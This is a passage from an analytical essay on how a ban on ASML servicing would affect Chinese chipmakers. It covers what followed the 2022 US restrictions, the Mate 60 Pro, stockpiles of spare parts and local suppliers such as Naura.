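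A ban would give Chinese fabs more incentive to get at machine data they can't read now. They already have the machines, and Chinese engineers have been dismantling ASML parts for years. But a fab that depends on ASML's goodwill has a strong reason not to break into the software of a machine worth tens of millions of dollars. After a ban, it would no longer have that reason, and it would need the data just to keep the machine working. His forecast also requires Chinese engineers to maintain the machines well, because a badly maintained machine mostly produces data about its own faults.

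The three forecasts may describe different years. Output could fall sharply at first, then recover as Chinese technicians learned the work, and China would end up with engineers who understood the machines far better than before. In that case, the disagreement is about how far output would fall and for how long. No published estimate of either rests on more than a few experts' opinions.

### What happened after October 2022

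China has been through a smaller withdrawal of support. When the US restricted the support US persons could give in October 2022, American toolmakers including Lam and KLA pulled engineers out of YMTC's plants within days, and ASML's American staff stopped serving Chinese customers.

YMTC and SMIC both kept producing, and advanced production in China did not collapse. In August 2023, less than a year later, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC.

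But Chinese technicians don't deserve all the credit. Fuller (2023) found that the US had licensed chipmaking equipment surprisingly loosely after October 2022, and he called SMIC's phone chip a direct result. Fabs still received American equipment under licence, and ASML's other staff could keep working on the lithography machines. The episode shows that Chinese fabs could get by for a while without some of their foreign engineers, but it is a poor guide to what they could do without parts, software and all of ASML's engineers at once.

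A restriction on ASML's own servicing is a somewhat closer comparison. Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that for a limited number of its machines in China, the company could provide service only without American content, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*. SMIC has expanded its advanced production since then, so losing American parts for some machines did not cripple it. But ASML's Dutch and other non-American engineers were still there to work around the problem.

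For simpler tools, the evidence supports Fouquet's argument. After Lam had to stop servicing some of its etching equipment, Naura began making replacements for parts that wear out. Applied Materials also had to end maintenance for some Chinese customers, which cost it $400 million in revenue in its 2025 financial year, according to TrendForce. But a part that holds a wafer in an etching chamber is much easier to copy than a lens. Chinese companies also already made their own etching tools, but had no comparable experience with immersion machines.

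### How long stockpiles would last

Chinese fabs have had plenty of time to prepare for a cutoff. In 2024 the Dutch government considered letting ASML's servicing licences lapse at the end of the year, and Evertiq reported a warning that this could severely disrupt SMIC's advanced production. This news gave fabs a reason to order extra parts. The Senate bill would give them at least another five months to prepare.

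How long a stockpile of spare parts lasts depends on how quickly each part wears out. Suppose SMIC's advanced lines use 72 machines, as in the earlier estimate, and China dismantles 50 others for spares. The 50 spares would last about eight months for a part that wears out once a year, and almost seven years for one that fails once in ten years. These lifetimes are invented, and used parts would not last as long as new ones. Still, the fabs would most urgently need the parts that wear out quickly, and a Chinese supplier could expect regular orders for those.

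Stockpiled machines are less useful than they look. Some of the ASML equipment in China in late 2023 had not been installed yet, and an uninstalled machine needs more expert help than one already in production. The Danish Institute for International Studies' *Export controls effectively constrain China's advance in microchip production* argues that smuggled machines can't solve China's problem because they need regular servicing. A legally bought machine would have the same weakness once ASML had to leave. Its owner could run it until something important broke, or use it for spare parts for the machines that make AI chips.
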